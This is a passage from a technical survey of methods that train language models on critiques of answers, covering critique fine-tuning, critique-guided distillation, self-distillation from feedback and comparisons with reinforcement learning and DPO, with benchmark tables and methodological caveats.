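| Critique | The units column is right, but the solution drops the carried 1. The tens column is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, so the sum is 42. Conclusion: wrong. | Yes |

The loss rewards writing the correct tens column and sum, because a critique of a wrong answer often includes most of a correct one. It never rewards giving 32 as the answer.

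### Gains over SFT on three base models

Wang, Yue and Chen took 50,000 questions from WebInstruct, a collection drawn from educational websites that is about two-thirds mathematics. Language models had extracted and polished its answers, and nobody had checked them. GPT-4o critiqued each answer and judged about 56% correct, which conflicts with the paper's other estimate that over half of them are wrong.

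For comparison, they ran SFT on three other sets of 50,000 examples: the original answers, answers that GPT-4o had judged correct, and new answers by GPT-4o. They started from 7-billion-parameter base models, which have had pretraining but no instruction training. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Base model | Before training | SFT, original answers | SFT, answers judged correct | SFT, GPT-4o's answers | Critiques |
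|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math | 20.3% | 16.1% | 21.8% | 24.0% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | 37.4% | 20.2% | 38.2% | 36.8% | 48.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 37.8% | 35.1% | 40.4% | 50.4% | 57.1% |

Training on critiques beat the best SFT result by 3.5, 10.4 and 6.7 points for the three models, which the paper's abstract rounds to 4 to 10. Training the models to imitate the original answers made all three worse, while training them on critiques of those same answers made them better.

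The size of the lead is less certain than its direction. Over 40% of the lead on Qwen2.5-Math comes from one benchmark, Minerva-Math, where the score was 42.3% against 25.7%. Wang, Yue and Chen also chose each model's best checkpoint by its score on 500 problems from MATH, one of the six tests. This probably inflated the scores of all the trained models a little.

They ran several controls on Qwen2.5-Math:

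- **Length.** Critiques are usually longer than answers, so they give the model more text to learn from. With critiques about as long as ordinary SFT answers, the model scored 55.2%, still above the 50.4% from GPT-4o's answers.
- **Teacher.** Critiques by the weaker GPT-4o-mini gave 52.0%. The paper sets this against the 40.4% from answers judged correct, but the lead over GPT-4o's own answers is only 1.6 points. The paper has no test of SFT on GPT-4o-mini's answers, which would be the fairest comparison.
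- **Source of the answers.** Critiques of answers written by Qwen2.5-Math itself gave 55.1%, two points less than critiques of the WebInstruct answers.

Adding good demonstrations lowered the score. Mixing in 50,000 examples from AceMath, a large set of worked solutions, reduced it to 54.8%, and training on the AceMath examples after the critiques reduced it to 51.6%.

### The comparison with SimpleRL

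Wang, Yue and Chen also compared their model with SimpleRL, an open project that applied DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning recipe to the same Qwen2.5-Math base model. SimpleRL used 32 Nvidia H100 chips for a day and a half, while critique fine-tuning used eight for an hour.

| Training | Chip-hours | Average of five benchmarks | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 1,152 | 48.9% | 33.3% |
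| Imitation of a stronger model, then reinforcement learning | 1,152 | 50.9% | 26.7% |
| Critique fine-tuning | 8 | 50.2% | 20.0% |

The averages are close, though the critique model's training used about 1/140 as much compute. On AIME, the hardest test, the critique model solved 6 of 30 problems and the two reinforcement learning models solved 10 and 8. Wang, Yue and Chen attribute this gap to chance, which is possible with so few problems.

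The eight hours don't include the compute GPT-4o used to write 50,000 critiques. In *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement*, Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) estimate that a related method needs about 40 chip-hours to generate its data and 8 to train. With a total of 48 hours, the advantage would be nearer 24 to 1, although their estimate is for older A100 chips. Reinforcement learning without the imitation stage also doesn't need a stronger model, only a way to check final answers.

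### Six hundred critiques of one problem

*Unleashing the Reasoning Potential of Pre-trained LLMs by Critique Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Nie and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with the original study, reduced the number of questions to one. In its main problem, the pressure of wind on a sail varies with the sail's area and the cube of the wind's speed. The problem gives the pressure at 8 miles per hour and asks what speed would produce a higher pressure on a larger sail.

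Ten open models each wrote ten solutions to one problem, and seven commercial models critiqued all 100. Wang, Nie and colleagues removed 43 of the 700 critiques for being wrong or inconsistent, then cut the rest to 600 by dropping the longest and shortest and sampling from what was left. As an SFT baseline, they had the same seven commercial models solve the problem and kept 600 correct solutions. A second baseline used a full dataset of 40,900 examples. The table also includes an earlier experiment by Yiping Wang and colleagues, who ran reinforcement learning on a single problem. The scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

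| Model | Before training | SFT, one problem | SFT, full dataset | Reinforcement learning, one problem | Critiques, one problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 21.1% | 18.5% | 22.2% | 33.8% | 32.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 17.5% | 15.4% | 16.5% | 19.0% | 21.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 27.3% | 22.9% | 28.9% | 40.2% | 42.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 27.1% | 24.6% | 25.8% | | 36.0% |

Training the 7-billion-parameter model took about 5 chip-hours, compared with more than 120 for reinforcement learning. The measured gain depends on how the starting model is tested. When Andreas Hochlehnert and colleagues tested it more thoroughly, it scored 32.2%, which would reduce the gain from 14.9 points to 10.0.

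The method also worked on logic puzzles. Training on critiques of one puzzle raised Qwen2.5-Math 7B's average score on three kinds of puzzle from 10.5% to between 20.4% and 26.4%, depending on which kind was used for training. SFT on one puzzle gave between 10.6% and 13.7%. Some of this gain may come from learning to give answers in a form the grader can read, since the model scored 5.0% or less on two of the three kinds before fine-tuning.

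Wang, Nie and colleagues then varied the mathematics problem. To measure difficulty, they had another model grade 100 attempts by Qwen2.5-Math 7B, giving one point for each correct solution and half a point for a partly correct one.

| Training problem | Points out of 100 | Average accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Wind on a sail | 49 | 42.2% |
| Common divisors of two numbers | 93 | 37.9% |
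| Equation of a circle | 83 | 38.7% |
| 2,023rd derivative of a function | 10 | 36.3% |
| All four together | | 40.1% |

They conclude that a moderately difficult problem works best, because it produces a mix of right and wrong solutions to critique. Only one of the four problems was moderately difficult, though, so something else about it could explain why it did best. Every problem raised the score by at least nine points. The method gave mixed results on models that were already strong at reasoning.

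### Judging errors, varied solutions or extra teacher text?

Much of the gain doesn't depend on the solutions containing mistakes, though the method's name suggests that the model improves by learning to find them. Qwen2.5-Math 7B nearly always solved the divisor problem, and most of the ten models that wrote the solutions were stronger, so nearly all the solutions were probably right. Training on critiques of them still raised the average by more than ten points.

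Many critiques also contain errors. Wang, Yue and Chen inspected 50 and found faults in about 20%. The sample critique in the one-problem study accepts a wind speed of 12, although the solution under review had correctly reached the cube root of 2,048, about 12.7. The critique's check of the answer gives 1,728 × 4 / 256 as 32, but the correct result is 27.

Training on critiques also did not make the models reliable judges of their own work. Wang, Yue and Chen had their trained model critique its solutions and try again when it found a fault. On MATH, this scored lower than answering directly at every sampling temperature where they tested both methods. The model missed errors and rejected correct solutions.

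*Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026) trains agents on an expert model's critiques of their individual turns, and reports that they learn more from the critiques than from corrected actions alone. Its loss gives critiques of correct turns a weight of only 0.1, chosen after testing several values, so criticism of mistakes seems to matter more for agents than it did in the mathematics experiments. The expert also wrote more useful critiques when it had information about the task that the agent lacked, and this helped more than detailed instructions on how to write them.

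A second possible cause is the variety of solutions to the same problem. Variety in the target text is not enough, because SFT on 600 different correct solutions lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 27.3% to 22.9%. Variety in the solutions being critiqued accounts for roughly a quarter to a third of the gain. The trained model scored 42.2% when ten models wrote the 100 solutions, but 37.6% or 38.7% when a single model wrote them all, depending on which model.

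The remaining possible explanation is that the gains come from training on a stronger model's text, since a critique usually includes correct reasoning. The original study's controls are evidence against this, because GPT-4o's answers helped less than its critiques did. Other researchers found a smaller and less consistent difference when the same teacher wrote both. When Kapusuzoglu and colleagues started from instruction-tuned models, the models trained on critiques scored two to three points lower than those trained on answers in two cases and two points higher in a third.

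The starting model seems to matter more than any of the three. The largest gains were in Qwen base models, which had seen a lot of mathematics in pretraining, while the one-problem method added only 4.2 points to Llama. Wang, Nie and colleagues cite Rulin Shao and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning with random or incorrect rewards also substantially raised the scores of Qwen2.5-Math models, but not those of Llama or OLMo models. This suggests that critique training mainly gets a base model to use mathematics it has already learned, for example by leading it to check each step in writing. Training on a problem about wind on a sail can't teach a model competition geometry, but it could change how the model approaches a geometry problem.

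### The loss of instruction following

Kapusuzoglu and colleagues object that the model is trained to write critiques but then used to write answers, which causes what they call format drift. They tested this with IFEval, which measures how well a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. Training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the original study's GPT-4o critiques lowered its score from 76.9% to 55.6%. The same model scored 77.5% after SFT on a teacher's answers instead.

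Wang, Yue and Chen had reported the opposite. Their Qwen2.5-Math model's score rose from 26.6% to 33.5% on IFEval and from 4.79 to 6.49 on MT Bench, a full point above the official instruction-trained version. The two results are compatible, because a base model has little instruction-following ability to lose, while a finished chat model has much more.

Kapusuzoglu and colleagues think the problem is inherent in training a model to write critiques. They also found the method sensitive to the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. On six benchmarks, the Llama model averaged 39.0% before training, 39.3% after critique training at a low rate and 30.1% at a rate five times higher. The original study used the higher rate, but with batches of 512 examples instead of 64, so its models went through far fewer updates. A lower learning rate or fewer updates might therefore do less damage.

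### Reading the critique instead of writing it

Kapusuzoglu and colleagues' remedy, critique-guided distillation, moves the critique into the prompt.

1. The student, the model to be trained, answers a question.
2. A stronger teacher critiques the answer.
3. The teacher writes a refined answer, having read the question, the student's answer and the critique.
4. The student trains to write the refined answer $\hat{y}$ with all three in its prompt.

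With $y'$ as the student's answer, the loss is

$$L = -\log p(\hat{y} \mid x, y', c)$$

For the earlier sum, the prompt contains the question, the answer 32 and the comment about the dropped carry, and the target is a correct worked addition. The student is therefore always trained to write answers. Unlike imitation learning from language feedback, the method keeps the draft and the comment in the training text.

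In use, the model receives only the question. The student's answers come from the model as it was before training. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) instead uses critiques of answers the model gives during training, a form of on-policy distillation covered in the next section.

The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks after training on 100,000 examples. Llama's teacher was a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and the teacher for S1.1, a small reasoning model, was the 32-billion-parameter version of S1.1.

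| Training | Llama 3.1 8B, WebInstruct | Llama 3.1 8B, MetaMathQA | S1.1 3B, WebInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| SFT on the dataset's answers | 35.5% | 40.8% | 40.1% |
| SFT on the teacher's answers | 43.7% | 43.4% | 41.7% |
| Critique fine-tuning | 41.5% | 45.5% | 38.9% |
| Critique-guided distillation | 46.9% | 47.0% | 46.1% |

The paper reports an average of 35.4% for the untrained S1.1 model, but the model's five scores average 39.7%, so the method gained 6.4 points on it, not the reported 10.7. More than half of the method's 5.4-point lead over critique fine-tuning in the first column comes from the AMC 2023 competition, where it solved 15 of 40 problems and critique fine-tuning solved 9.

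The Llama model still followed instructions well, scoring 76.1% on IFEval, and its HumanEval score rose from 59.7% to 64.6% although the training data contained no code. On Qwen2.5-Math 7B, critique-guided distillation with the S1.1 teacher reached 49.0%. Critique fine-tuning with the same teacher reached 42.2% when its five scores are re-averaged, though the paper reports 46.9%. With the original GPT-4o critiques, critique fine-tuning reached 48.9%, only 0.1 points behind critique-guided distillation.

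Kapusuzoglu and colleagues tested whether the student uses the critique by training on about 10,000 problems and changing only the critique in the prompt.

| Critique in the training prompt | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the student's actual answer | 55.5% | 31.7% | 12.2% |
| The same generic sentence every time | 54.0% | 26.7% | 7.8% |
| Taken from an unrelated problem | 53.3% | 18.3% | 6.7% |

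Relevant critiques did best on all three tests, and irrelevant ones did worse than an uninformative sentence. The content of the critiques therefore matters somewhat, but the effect is only 1.5 points on MATH-500, the largest test. In another experiment, the average score was 36.8% after training on critiques of wrong answers alone, 38.6% on critiques of right answers alone, and 39.9% on an equal mix. Here too, the model learned at least as much from critiques of right answers as from critiques of wrong ones.

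Part of the improvement shows up as longer answers. On AIME 2024, the trained Llama model wrote an average of 2,110 words per problem, up from 477, and solved 5 of 30 problems with greedy decoding, up from 1. When both models had 32 tries at each problem, the trained one solved 37.8% at least once and the original 36.7%. The training made a correct solution more likely on a given try, but barely increased the share of problems the model could solve within 32 tries.

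### Reasoning models that critique themselves

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 often reconsider their work to no effect. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) trains such models on their own critiques. The model solves a problem and then critiques the solution, reasoning at length both times. The training data includes only critiques that end with the correct final answer. The method, self-critique fine-tuning, needs reference answers but no stronger model.

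They compared it with SFT on an equal number of the model's own correct solutions. Most of the models had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. DeepScaleR is a small model that had already been trained with reinforcement learning. The scores are averages across MATH-500, GPQA and two years of AIME.

| Model | Before training | SFT on its own correct solutions | Its own critiques | Critiques, then reinforcement learning |
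|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B | 42.0% | 41.7% | 42.5% | |
| DeepScaleR 1.5B | 47.2% | 46.1% | 47.3% | 50.7% |
| R1-Distill 7B | 58.5% | 59.1% | 61.7% | 65.1% |
| R1-Distill 14B | 68.1% | 68.6% | 69.8% | |

The gains are much smaller than on base models, and close to zero for the smallest models. Wang, Song and colleagues suggest that small models may lack the capacity to use the critiques.

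Training the 7-billion-parameter model on the original WebInstruct critiques lowered its accuracy on AIME 2024 from 55.6% to 44.8%. Those critiques are short, and training on them probably taught the model to stop reasoning sooner, which hurts accuracy more on problems that need thousands of tokens. When the training texts were long ones written by DeepSeek-R1, critiques gave 60.2% and ordinary solutions gave 59.2%, a gap small enough to be chance. For a model that already produces long reasoning, the length of the training text mattered far more than whether it was a critique or a solution.

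Wang, Song and colleagues also report that reflection became more effective. They measure this by the share of reflection words, such as "wait", that appear in correct answers, which rose from 0.38 to 0.43 for the 7-billion-parameter model. This share rises whenever a model gets more answers right, even if the reflections contribute nothing, so it can't show that they caused the gain.

A direct test of correction gives clearer evidence. A weaker model had solved 7 of the 30 AIME problems, and the 7-billion-parameter model critiqued and corrected the weaker model's answers. Before training, it left only 6 right, because it made two correct answers wrong and fixed one wrong answer. After self-critique training, 10 were right, and after the reinforcement learning stage, 15 were. The untrained model could solve more than half of these problems from the question alone, so reading a wrong solution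 first seems to have misled it.

The reinforcement learning stage rewards correct final answers and good reflections, which a language-model judge scores from 0 to 10. A reflection with a correct step marked wrong or a wrong step marked correct scores at most 2. In tests with DeepScaleR on AIME 2024, either reward alone gave about 42% to 44% accuracy, while the two together gave close to 49%. Reinforcement learning also gave better results when it started from the self-critique model than from the original model or the SFT version.

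*Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) puts the critiques inside the solution. A strong model such as GPT-5 comments on each step of a smaller model's reasoning and marks it right or wrong, and the smaller model trains with SFT on the steps and comments together. The training data leaves out any solution where a program's check of the final answer disagrees with the strong model's verdict. Like Double-Checker, the trained model writes critiques when answering questions, but it does so after every step rather than after the whole solution. Reinforcement learning follows, because the SFT stage can't go beyond the examples in its data.

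## Distilling feedback into the model, in 2026

Critique-guided distillation puts the critique in the training prompt, but a teacher still has to write a corrected answer for the model to imitate. Self-distillation from feedback doesn't need a corrected answer. The model answers a question, and a person, a program or another model comments on the answer. The developer then runs the model over the same answer twice, once with the comment in the prompt and once without. Training moves the predictions made without the comment toward those made with it, so the model acts as its own teacher. In use, the model receives only the question.

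Amanda Askell and colleagues had distilled a fixed prompt into a model this way in 2021. In January 2026 Jonas Hübotter and colleagues used text specific to each answer, such as the error output of a program the model had written. That same month Siyan Zhao and colleagues gave the teacher a reference solution.

### The loss, and one wrong line

With $x$ as the question, $y$ as an answer sampled from the student and $c$ as the critique, the loss is

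$$L = \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi_T(\cdot \mid x, c, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\bigr)$$

The teacher $\pi_T$ is either the current model or a frozen copy of the starting model, and no gradient flows through it. Some methods swap the two distributions in the divergence. In the form above, the gradient with respect to each logit is $p_k - Q_k$, as in SFT, but the target $Q$ is the teacher's whole distribution instead of a single demonstrated token.

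Suppose the model answers "7 + 5 = 12, write down the 2. 1 + 2 = 3. The answer is 32." A critic comments that the tens column leaves out the carried 1 and should be 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. For comparison, a second teacher has a reference solution in its prompt that uses a different method, 17 + 20 = 37 and 37 + 5 = 42. The probabilities in the table are invented. Each change is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's, so a negative number marks a token to which the teacher gives a lower probability than the student does.

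| Token the student wrote | Student | Teacher with critique | Change | Teacher with reference | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "7" (the opening) | 0.60 | 0.65 | +0.08 | 0.10 | −1.79 |
| "12" | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 | 0 |
| "write" | 0.50 | 0.60 | +0.18 | 0.20 | −0.92 |
| "=" (after "1 + 2") | 0.80 | 0.10 | −2.08 | 0.40 | −0.69 |
| "3" | 0.95 | 0.90 | −0.05 | 0.90 | −0.05 |
| "32" | 0.90 | 0.50 | −0.59 | 0.30 | −1.10 |

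When the teacher is given the critique, most of the change in probability falls on the "=", where the student should have written "+" to add the carried 1. When the teacher is given the reference solution, it also lowers the probability of "7" and "write", which are not mistakes. It doesn't lower the probability of "3" in either case, because 1 + 2 is 3 once the carry has been left out.

Suppose that at the "=", the student gives "+" a probability of 0.15 and the teacher, which sees the critique, gives it 0.85. Training pushes "+" up and "=" down by 0.70 each. SFT on a revised answer would push "+" up by 0.85, but it would also train on every other word the reviser chose, with the reviser's own text as the prefix.

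GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to one prompt, gives each answer a single score. If two of four answers are right, every token of a wrong one gets an advantage of −1, including the correct "7 + 5 = 12". If all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026) cites a proof by Hübotter and colleagues that the gradient of self-distillation has the same form as GRPO's, but with a separate advantage for each token. The changes in the table are these per-token advantages.

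### Learning from a second attempt

The teacher can also write an answer, which brings the method closer to SFT on revised responses. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, have the model answer, receive feedback and answer again. Ordinary reinforcement learning on both attempts improved the second but barely helped the first, which is the only one a user sees when no critic is present. They therefore train the model to give its second answer $y_1$ in response to the bare question, following the direction

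$$A(y_1)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)$$

where $A$ is the advantage. Setting $A$ to 1 for correct second answers and 0 for the rest gives plain SFT on successful revisions, which did worse in their tests.

Song and colleagues use the average reward of the first attempts as the baseline for the second attempts. If two of eight first attempts were right, a correct second attempt gets an advantage of +0.75 and a wrong one −0.25. Suppose instead that the baseline were the average reward of the second attempts, that feedback makes those attempts right 95% of the time, and that the model writes eight for each question. On about two-thirds of questions, all eight would be right and their advantages would be zero, even if most of the first attempts were wrong.

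The second answer came from a prompt that included feedback, so in theory training should also correct for this by multiplying by the answer's probability without the feedback divided by its probability with it. This ratio compounds over tokens, so if each of 200 tokens is 5% less likely without the feedback, the ratio for the answer is about 0.00004. Leaving out the correction biases the gradient, but Song and colleagues found that training was more stable and gave better results without it.

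Their other method adds a loss for predicting the feedback, much as critique fine-tuning does. They report that both methods beat ordinary reinforcement learning on reasoning puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing.

### Step-by-step critiques against reference solutions

Kara and Ersoy varied only the contents of the teacher's prompt. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 282 mathematics problems that it had solved in fewer than 5 of 16 tries. In one version, the prompt included a critique written by a 32-billion-parameter model, which compared the student's answer with a reference solution. The critique copied the student's correct steps, replaced the first wrong step with a right one in the student's notation, and finished the solution from there. In another version, the prompt included the reference solution itself. They tested each model with 12 tries at each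 of 30 problems.

| Training | Correct tries | Problems where the most common answer was right | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 19.7% | 26.7% | 76.7% |
| Teacher with reference solution | 30.6% | 43.3% | 86.7% |
| Teacher with step-aligned critique | 35.8% | 56.7% | 90.0% |

The critique beats the reference solution by four problems in the third column and one in the last. Kara and Ersoy also picked each method's best checkpoint separately for each measure, on the same 30 problems. The order of the methods is plausible, but the margins could easily differ on a larger test.

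Their plots of the per-token change resemble the invented table. On a fully correct answer, the teacher given the reference solution lowered the probability of almost every token, while the teacher given the critique raised it. Training with a reference solution thus penalises the student's phrasing as well as its errors.

The step-aligned critique contains a complete corrected solution, so the experiment mostly compares a solution close to the student's draft with one written independently. FIGA's minimal revisions had a similar advantage over fresh reference answers in SFT.

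### When the teacher copies the critique

The wording of the critique can reverse its effect. When Kara and Ersoy's critic quoted the wrong step in full before correcting it, the teacher raised the probability of the wrong step. When the critic wrote "This step is correct" without repeating the step, the teacher shifted toward other phrasings and lowered the probability of correct work.

They suspect the cause is induction heads, parts of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and predict whatever followed it. If the critique quotes a mistake, these parts can copy it. Their critic therefore repeats the correct steps and leaves out the wrong one. As a result, some of the signal on the correct steps comes from copying, not from judging them correct.

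### Why a reference solution does not locate the error

Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, tested the same question on wrong answers to logic puzzles and mathematics problems, using language models to mark the sentences where the reasoning failed. They compared the teacher's reaction in the 20 tokens after the first error with its reaction after sound sentences earlier in the same answer, and expressed the difference in standard deviations of its reactions after those sound sentences. To remove the effect of having more text in the prompt, they subtracted the teacher's reaction when its prompt contained a reference or critique from a different problem.

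A signal is useful only if the teacher's predictions change more at the error than elsewhere (a positive shift) and the effect on the student's text at the error is negative. The table shows results for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model acting as both student and teacher.

| In the teacher's prompt | Puzzles: shift at the error | Puzzles: effect on the student's text | Harder mathematics: shift at the error | Harder mathematics: effect on the student's text |
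|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | −0.17 | +0.11 | +0.07 | +0.17 |
| Critique by GPT-5.2 | +0.75 | −0.62 | +0.78 | −0.54 |
| Critique by the model itself | +0.16 | −0.07 | +0.18 | −0.07 |

The reference solution had almost no effect specific to the error. The signal it produced, averaged over the whole answer, also did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones to the same problem.

Maniparambil and colleagues argue that a model has to search for an error to find it. Writing a critique makes the teacher compare the student's answer with the reference, which it never has to do if it only assigns probabilities to the student's next token. The evidence for this is strong for large critics and weak for small ones. GPT-5.2 quoted a passage within five sentences of a marked error in 57% to 67% of wrong answers. The 1.7-billion-parameter model did so in only 18% to 21%, although it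 was allowed to name up to five places. In one case it listed a line of its own instructions as the student's mistake.

These critiques quote a few words of the wrong step and then give a reason. The quote mostly determines where the teacher's predictions change, and the reason determines whether they move away from the error. On the puzzles, removing the reason shrank the effect on the student's text from −0.62 to −0.16. With an 8-billion-parameter teacher, the quote alone raised the probability of the student's text (+0.21), which fits Kara and Ersoy's explanation that teachers copy.

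A critique also made the teacher more likely to start a correction. On the puzzles, a word such as "Wait" or "But" became its most likely next token at 23.9% of the positions examined after errors, compared with 7.7% after sound sentences. With the reference solution, the figure was 4.9% after both errors and sound sentences.

The training results favour critiques less clearly. Maniparambil and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on 320 logic puzzles for 100 steps and tested it on larger puzzles. GRPO alone reached 50.9%. Adding a reference-based teacher signal gave 56.7%, adding critiques gave 56.4%, and adding both gave 60.6%. The combination reached 59.3% when the model's own critiques replaced those from a stronger model. The reference-based signal barely locates errors but helped as much as critiques, which do locate them, so locating errors can't be the only way that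 self-distillation improves a model.

### Rubrics in the teacher's prompt

A rubric lists what a good answer to a particular question must contain, but not how to reach it. Developers usually have a language model grade an answer against the rubric and train on the total score. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reward Supervision*, put the rubric in the teacher's prompt instead, so that different criteria can affect different tokens. They first train a model to write rubrics, using self-distillation with the reference answer in the teacher's prompt. They then give its rubrics to the teacher of the model that answers questions.

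They tested an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on six sets of questions, mostly scientific. On some of them a language model graded the answers.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 65.9 |
| SFT on worked solutions | 65.4 |
| GRPO | 69.2 |
| GRPO with rubric scores | 69.6 |
| Self-distillation, reference answer | 69.7 |
| Self-distillation, rubric | 70.6 |
| Self-distillation, rubric from another question | 70.0 |

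The last row is the most informative. A rubric written for an unrelated question produced 4.1 of the 4.7 points gained, and a generic rubric used for every question produced 4.0. Pei and colleagues got a similar result with their unrelated Wikipedia article.

Gu and colleagues suggest that the teacher repairs a bad rubric using the reference answer. But by their description of the method, the teacher is given only the question and the rubric at this stage. A simpler explanation is that almost any list of criteria prompts the model to answer more carefully, and that training makes it do so by default.

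### A weak critic for a stronger model

Most of the critics so far were stronger than the student or had access to the solution. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* tests whether a model weaker than the student can be a useful critic, since noticing a missing condition may be easier than solving the problem.

Before any training, a 3.8-billion-parameter model commented on a 14-billion-parameter model's answers, and the larger model then revised them. On IFEval, which tests whether models follow checkable instructions, accuracy on a single try rose from 61.6% to 72.1%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it rose only from 50.5% to 52.0%. With 16 tries, the share of GPQA questions answered correctly at least once rose from 83.8% to 90.4%, but these questions have four options, so anything that makes a model change its answer more often will raise that figure.

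To produce training data, the stronger model answers, the weak one comments, and the stronger one revises. A comment enters the training data only if the revised answer is correct and the comment passes a relevance check. Each epoch uses new answers and comments, because the model's mistakes change as it learns.

On IFEval, the average accuracy of the 14-billion-parameter model rose from 61.6% to a peak of 68.7% and stayed there. In the science experiment, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 129 questions with comments from a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy on 121 other questions rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the last epoch. The tables compare the trained models only with the untrained ones, so they don't show whether the weak comments did better than SFT on the same revised answers would have.

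The filter also weakens the claim about oversight, because it needs a way to check the revised answer. A supervisor who can already tell right answers from wrong ones could also use ordinary reinforcement learning. The critic models in Kara and Ersoy and in Maniparambil and colleagues likewise had the reference solution in their prompts.

### Teachers that follow a wrong prefix

In the table at the start of this section, the teacher with the critique still gave "32" a probability of 0.5, because the line before it led to that number. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) measures how often this happens when the teacher is a separate, larger model. The teacher is a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, and the student has 1.7 billion. Self-distillation has the same problem, because its teacher also predicts from the student's text.

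The experiment cut the student's answers at several points and had the teacher finish them. When the student's answer was wrong, on problems that the teacher could usually solve, the teacher's success rate fell from 82% for cuts at the start to 29% for cuts near the end, and 35% of its late continuations reached the student's wrong answer. When the student's answer was correct, the teacher's success rate never fell below 93%. About a third of all training tokens came after prefixes from which the teacher succeeded less than 20% of the time.

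The teacher could still recognise the errors. Another model judged that 73% to 81% of the errors the teacher flagged were real, and this share did not depend on how badly the teacher continued the text.

CriticOPD, the repair that the same paper proposes, uses this ability. The teacher lists the errors in a wrong answer, with the reference answer to help it. The student's text stays as it is through the paragraph with the last error, and the student then writes the rest again with the critique in its prompt. If $\tilde{y}$ is the new text and $\tau$ the point where the rewriting starts, the loss is

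$$L = \sum_{t \ge \tau} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, \tilde{y}_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_T(\cdot \mid x, \tilde{y}_{<t}, c)\bigr)$$

Only the teacher, not the student, has the critique. The result resembles a correction trace with the mistake masked. Rewriting raised the teacher's success rate, measured three-quarters of the way through the new text, from 14% to 67%.

The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

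| Training | 0.6-billion student | 1.7-billion student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.4% | 34.1% |
| SFT on the teacher's solutions | 23.8% | 46.7% |
| On-policy distillation | 34.8% | 50.1% |
| The same, with the reference answer in the teacher's prompt | 36.6% | 51.0% |
| CriticOPD | 38.9% | 54.7% |

Changing one part at a time shows which parts matter, though each test used only one training run. With generic feedback in place of the critique and the reference answer, the larger student scored 53.1%, so specific feedback accounts for only about a third of the lead over plain on-policy distillation. Without the critique in the teacher's prompt, the score was 52.5%. When the student had only the reference answer while rewriting, the score fell to 48.7%, below plain on-policy distillation, probably because the student learned to write down the given answer without deriving it.

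To test whether the CriticOPD student had learned to recover from mistakes, the researchers had both distilled students continue 150 wrong answers to problems outside the training set. The CriticOPD student's success rate was 2.3 percentage points higher on average, and about 4 points higher when continuing from near the end of an answer. The two students did equally well when continuing from correct prefixes. The CriticOPD student also wrote longer answers, which accounts for part of its gain on the benchmarks, but it still led when the answers were the same length.

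## Measured results against preference optimization

Most of the methods in the previous sections were compared only with plain SFT. A developer who can collect preference pairs also wants to know how these methods compare with DPO, or with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older approach of fitting a reward model and then training the language model to score higher on it, usually with PPO. Few studies make this comparison directly, and several of those give one side better data or more tuning.

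### SFT on the chosen answers

In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO against PPO and several forms of SFT. In one task, GPT-2 large continued the first few words of a film review, and a sentiment classifier scored how positive the result was. The classifier also produced the preference pairs, so the true reward was known. Across 22 training runs, DPO earned the highest reward at every level of divergence from the reference model, beating a version of PPO that trained directly on the classifier's scores.

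The second task was summarising Reddit posts with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 compared each summary with one written by a person. DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO 57%. Further SFT on the chosen summaries did not significantly improve the SFT model that DPO and PPO also started from. The chosen summaries came from a similar SFT model, so training on them amounts to one round of best-of-two filtering with a noisy judge, which can't change a model much.

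Rafailov and colleagues also list an "unlikelihood" baseline and cite Welleck and colleagues for it, but the formula in their appendix is different. It raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a coefficient between 0 and 1 on the second term. The loss for that second term is $\log p$, which has no minimum, whereas the unlikelihood loss is $-\log(1-p)$, which cannot fall below zero. On Reddit posts the trained model wrote the word "when" dozens of times in a row, and they left the baseline out of the summary and dialogue results. This is good evidence against unbounded gradient ascent on whole answers, but it doesn't test the bounded unlikelihood loss.

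The PPO results need similar care. For dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues took a public model that another group had trained with PPO, but found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the base 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. That failure probably reflects a poor training run more than a weakness of PPO. They then used the best of 128 sampled answers as a stand-in for PPO, and DPO did about as well.

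### GPT-4 and people as judges

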